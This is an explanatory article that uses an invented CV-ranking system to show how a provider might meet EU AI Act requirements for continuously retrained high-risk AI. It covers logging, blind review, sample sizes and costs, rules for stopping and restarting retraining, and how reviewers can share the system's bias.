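The system and figures in this example are invented. A provider sells software that processes 100,000 job applications a month for several employers. It produces one output per application, containing a score that determines the applicant's ranking, a list of the job requirements the applicant seems to meet, and a short summary of the CV. The provider retrains the software every month, and both the rankings and the summaries can enter the next training set.

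The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Because the retraining follows a monthly schedule, the provider assumes that its system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4). The provider described this schedule in the conformity assessment before the first release.

The provider uses a published list of questions for recruitment systems to decide what evidence to keep. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions. The list has no official status, and the team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, has yet to evaluate it in user studies. The list gives no sample sizes or review times, so the provider has to work these out itself.

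### What the system logs

For each application, the system logs the time, the model version and the full output. It also logs whether a recruiter opened the application, whether they saw the score before deciding, what they decided, and any corrections to the summary. The Act requires automatic logs but does not list these fields. A practical test, from one of the guiding questions, is whether the logged details are enough to reconstruct each event.

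Applicants state their sex and age on a separate form that is kept from both the recruiters and the model. The provider uses the answers to sort applications into six groups, women and men in each of three age bands. Sex and age are not among the "special categories" of personal data, so the provider does not need the exception in Article 4a, which it would need for ethnic origin or disability.

### Which records stay out of training

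At the end of the month, a program draws 299 applications at random from each of the six groups, whatever their scores. These 1,794 records never enter a training set. Reviewers check them, and the provider then uses them to test the retrained version.

That leaves 98,206 applications. Suppose recruiters opened about 30,000 of them and never opened the other 68,000 because the system had ranked them too low. If the provider recorded the unread applications as rejections, the next version would learn from the old version's low scores. The provider therefore leaves them out, except for 1,000 chosen at random, which the employers have agreed recruiters will read without seeing the scores. Each of these 1,000 decisions counts 68 times in training, to represent all the unread applications.

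Decisions that recruiters made after seeing a score get a lower weight. A summary enters the training set only if a program can match each of its claims to a line in the CV.

Once the provider has documented this selection, it has to keep to it. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that can matter for a system's conformity, including a new data source, relabelling and an altered validation protocol. If the provider started buying CVs from a job board, or cut the sample from 299 to 100 to save money, it would have to check whether the change still fell within its original plan.

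### Review without the system's answer

The reviewers have experience in recruitment, but they did not build the system and took no part in the original decisions. They see the CV and the employer's written criteria, but not the score, the summary or the recruiter's decision. For each required criterion, they note whether the applicant meets it and which line of the CV shows this.

A program compares these notes with the system's output. If they differ, a second reviewer sees both answers without knowing which came from the system, and decides which is right. An output counts as wrong if it misjudges a required criterion or its summary contradicts the CV.

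This definition is deliberately narrow. Two reviewers asked to pick the best applicant would probably disagree in far more than one case in 100, so an error limit of 1% would mean little. To monitor the ranking as a whole, the provider compares how often applicants from each group reach the shortlist.

The Act does not require blind review. Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This rule concerns the recruiters who use the system, and a provider could address it with training or a better screen design. Blind review is a stronger safeguard for the test labels because reviewers who have not seen the system's output cannot copy it.

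### Sample sizes and staff hours

If 1% of a group's outputs are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of containing no errors. Finding no errors therefore supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. One sample of 299 from all applicants would provide little evidence about any single group, since a group that makes up 5% of applicants would contribute only about 15 records. Checking each of six groups to the same standard takes 6 × 299 = 1,794 reviews.

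The table assumes that a review takes six minutes and costs €40 an hour.

| Error limit | Errors allowed per group | Reviews per group | Reviews for six groups | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 1,794 | 179 | €7,200 |
| 1% | 3 | 773 | 4,638 | 464 | €18,600 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 17,970 | 1,797 | €71,900 |

The work in the first row would take one full-time employee slightly more than a month. A system that passes could still produce almost 1,000 wrong outputs a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 100 wrong outputs a month, would take about twelve full-time employees.

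The stricter limit is even harder to verify in small groups. In a group with 1,000 applications a month, 0.1% is a single output. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewers would have to check 950 of the 1,000 outputs.

Combining several months of reviews would not show that each version of the system meets the stricter limit. Ten months without an error would give 2,990 reviews per group, almost exactly the number in the last row. But the system retrains every month, so the combined result describes the average of ten versions, and that average could meet the limit even if one version did not.

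A rule that allows no errors also stops many good systems. If the true error rate is 0.1% in every group, a tenth of the limit, the chance that all six samples contain no errors is only 17%. Allowing three errors in each sample of 773 reviews raises the chance of passing to 95%, but requires more than twice as many reviews every month.

As a compromise, the provider starts with 299 reviews per group. If a group's sample contains an error, the provider draws a new sample of 773 from that group and accepts up to three errors. With a true error rate of 0.1%, the second samples add about 120 hours in an average month. A group with 1% wrong outputs now has two chances to pass by luck, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to almost 10%. The provider therefore has to claim 90% confidence instead of 95%, and it has to set the rule before it sees any results.

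These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. The provider can test this by planting outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, a sample of 299 with no detected errors supports an error rate below 1.25%, not 1%. Supporting a rate below 1% would then take 373 reviews per group, or 2,238 in total.

### Who can stop the cycle and who can restart it

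Four events stop the cycle automatically:

- A group fails its second sample, so the provider does not train on that month's outputs.
- More than 0.5% of outputs have no complete log entry, which has the same consequence.
- The retrained version fails the release test, so the old version stays in use.
- After release, the shortlisting rate for a group leaves the range stated in the technical documentation, so the provider restores the previous version.

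The Act does not prescribe these stops. Article 15(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, says only that robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. But a provider that detected a biased output and trained on it anyway would struggle to argue that it had reduced the risk of a feedback loop as far as possible, so it is reasonable to read the duty as calling for a stop.

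People also need to be able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how a hospital might divide this responsibility among a radiologist who overrides a single wrong result, a governance committee that limits the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead who suspends it. In the recruitment example, any recruiter can disregard a score or correct a summary. The employer's head of recruitment can switch the system off for one type of job or altogether. At the provider, any reviewer can stop the retraining, even if none of the automatic conditions applies.

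The first two of these powers follow from the Act. Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the article requires that a human "be able to override", not that one be present. The employer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's approval for every departure from the ranking would probably not have that authority.

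The Act does not cover the opposite override, restarting a cycle that a test has stopped. In this example, a restart needs a written reason and the signatures of the compliance officer and an engineer from outside the release team. They might restart the cycle because a logging fault has been repaired, or because a supposed error was a reviewer's misreading. They can't waive a failed second sample. The managers responsible for sales and release dates have no vote because they have the most to gain from a restart.

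Stopping the system does not help the applicants it has already ranked. One guiding question is what happens to cases that a system processed before it was halted. Here, the provider sends employers a list of the affected applications for jobs that are still open, and recruiters reread those applications.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident", as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If the investigation found that the system had unlawfully discriminated against older applicants, the provider would probably have to inform the authorities as well as restore the previous version.

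If the cycle keeps failing, the provider may have to stop retraining on this data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which covers AI projects in EU institutions, similarly recommends adding measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, and looking for a different solution if reasonable measures are not enough. The guidance does not interpret the AI Act, so for this provider it is only good practice.

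### Evidence to keep

The table lists each step, the evidence the provider keeps and the guiding questions it helps answer. For example, 10.2.f.2 is the second question on Article 10(2)(f). The last column shows whether each step is a requirement of the Act, a reasonable reading of it, or only good practice.

| Step | Evidence | Guiding questions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the monthly retraining | Permitted data, limits, tests and conditions for rollback | Annex IV.2.f.1–4 | Required |
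| Log outputs and events | Automatic logs with model versions | 12.1.1–12.1.4 | Required |
| Log whether recruiters saw the score | An extra field in the log | 15.4.14 | Reasonable reading |
| Examine how outputs return to the data, and reduce any bias | Analysis of unread and rejected applications, with the measures taken | 10.2.f.2, 10.2.g.12–14, 15.4.15–18 | Required |
| Read 1,000 low-ranked applications at random | Selection records and training weights | 10.2.g.13 | Good practice |
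| Hold back test cases | List of records and the program that drew them | 10.2.e.4 | Reasonable reading |
| Review the sample blind | Reviewers' notes, disagreements and the share of planted errors they caught | 14.4.b.5, Annex IV.2.e.5 | Good practice |
| Test every retrained version | Results by group | 9.8.1, Annex IV.2.f.3 | Reasonable reading |
| Document the tests | Reports dated and signed by the people responsible | Annex IV.2.g.7–8 | Required |
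| Let employers override outputs and stop the system | Description of the controls and a log of their use | 14.4.d.3–7, 14.4.e.1–3 | Required |
| Stop retraining after a failed test | Record of each stop and its cause | Annex IV.2.f.2, 15.4.18 | Reasonable reading |
| Require two signatures for a restart | Signed decision with reasons | Annex IV.2.f.3 | Good practice |
| Monitor the released version | Monitoring plan and monthly results | Annex IV.9.1–5 | Required |

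Punzi and colleagues wrote the list of questions for a system that uses another company's language model without further training, so they left out Annex IV(2)(d), on training data. This provider retrains its system, so it has to add that part itself, describing where the records came from, how it selected them and who or what labelled them. For a system that learns from its own output, this is probably the most important document in the file.

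Under Article 72, the monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on software for human resources, notes that Article 16 also requires providers to take corrective action when necessary. An authority investigating one month's release could use this documentation to trace that release from the random draw to the signed test report, and to see how often the provider had restarted a stopped cycle and why.

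### A bias that the reviewers share

The procedure would miss a mistake that both the system and the reviewers make. Suppose 4% of the applicants in one group hold a foreign vocational certificate that is legally equivalent to the one the job requires. Neither the system nor the reviewers recognise it, so both treat the criterion as unmet. The program that compares their answers finds no difference for these applicants, so the group can pass although at least 4% of its outputs are wrong.

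The reviewers could easily make the same mistake as the system, because it learned from recruiters' decisions and they have the same professional background. Blind review only stops them from copying the system's answer. A sample ten times larger would not help, and neither would planted errors, because the people who plant them may not know about the certificate. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes the more general point that human oversight relies on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that studies have found them to be poor at it.

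One guiding question is whether the provider treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent. It could expose this mistake if somebody looked up the certificates. Reviewers who trained in other countries might also notice it. But neither would reveal a bias that nobody has thought of.

Later outcomes can provide evidence that does not depend on the reviewers. Suppose recruiters read the applications of 1,000 randomly chosen low-ranked applicants each month, and employers hire ten of them, or 120 a year. The employers later report who passed probation. If holders of the foreign certificate pass more often than other hires with the same scores, the system has probably underrated them.

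With so few hires, the evidence builds up slowly. If 20 of the 120 held the certificate and 90% of them passed, compared with 75% of the others, the 15-point gap could still be due to chance, because its margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

The outcomes are also biased. Recruiters who do not recognise the certificate will hire few people who hold it, even when they read the applications without a score. To learn more, employers would have to interview some applicants whom their own recruiters had turned down, and it is much harder to get employers to agree to that. Managers may also judge the new employees by the same prejudices. Measures that depend less on opinion, such as professional exam results, would be more reliable where they exist.

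The first outcomes would arrive more than a year after the applications. By then, the system would have retrained at least twelve times on labels that gave the certificate no value. The provider would need the CVs and logs from the first month to find and correct those labels, long after the six-month minimum for keeping logs had passed.
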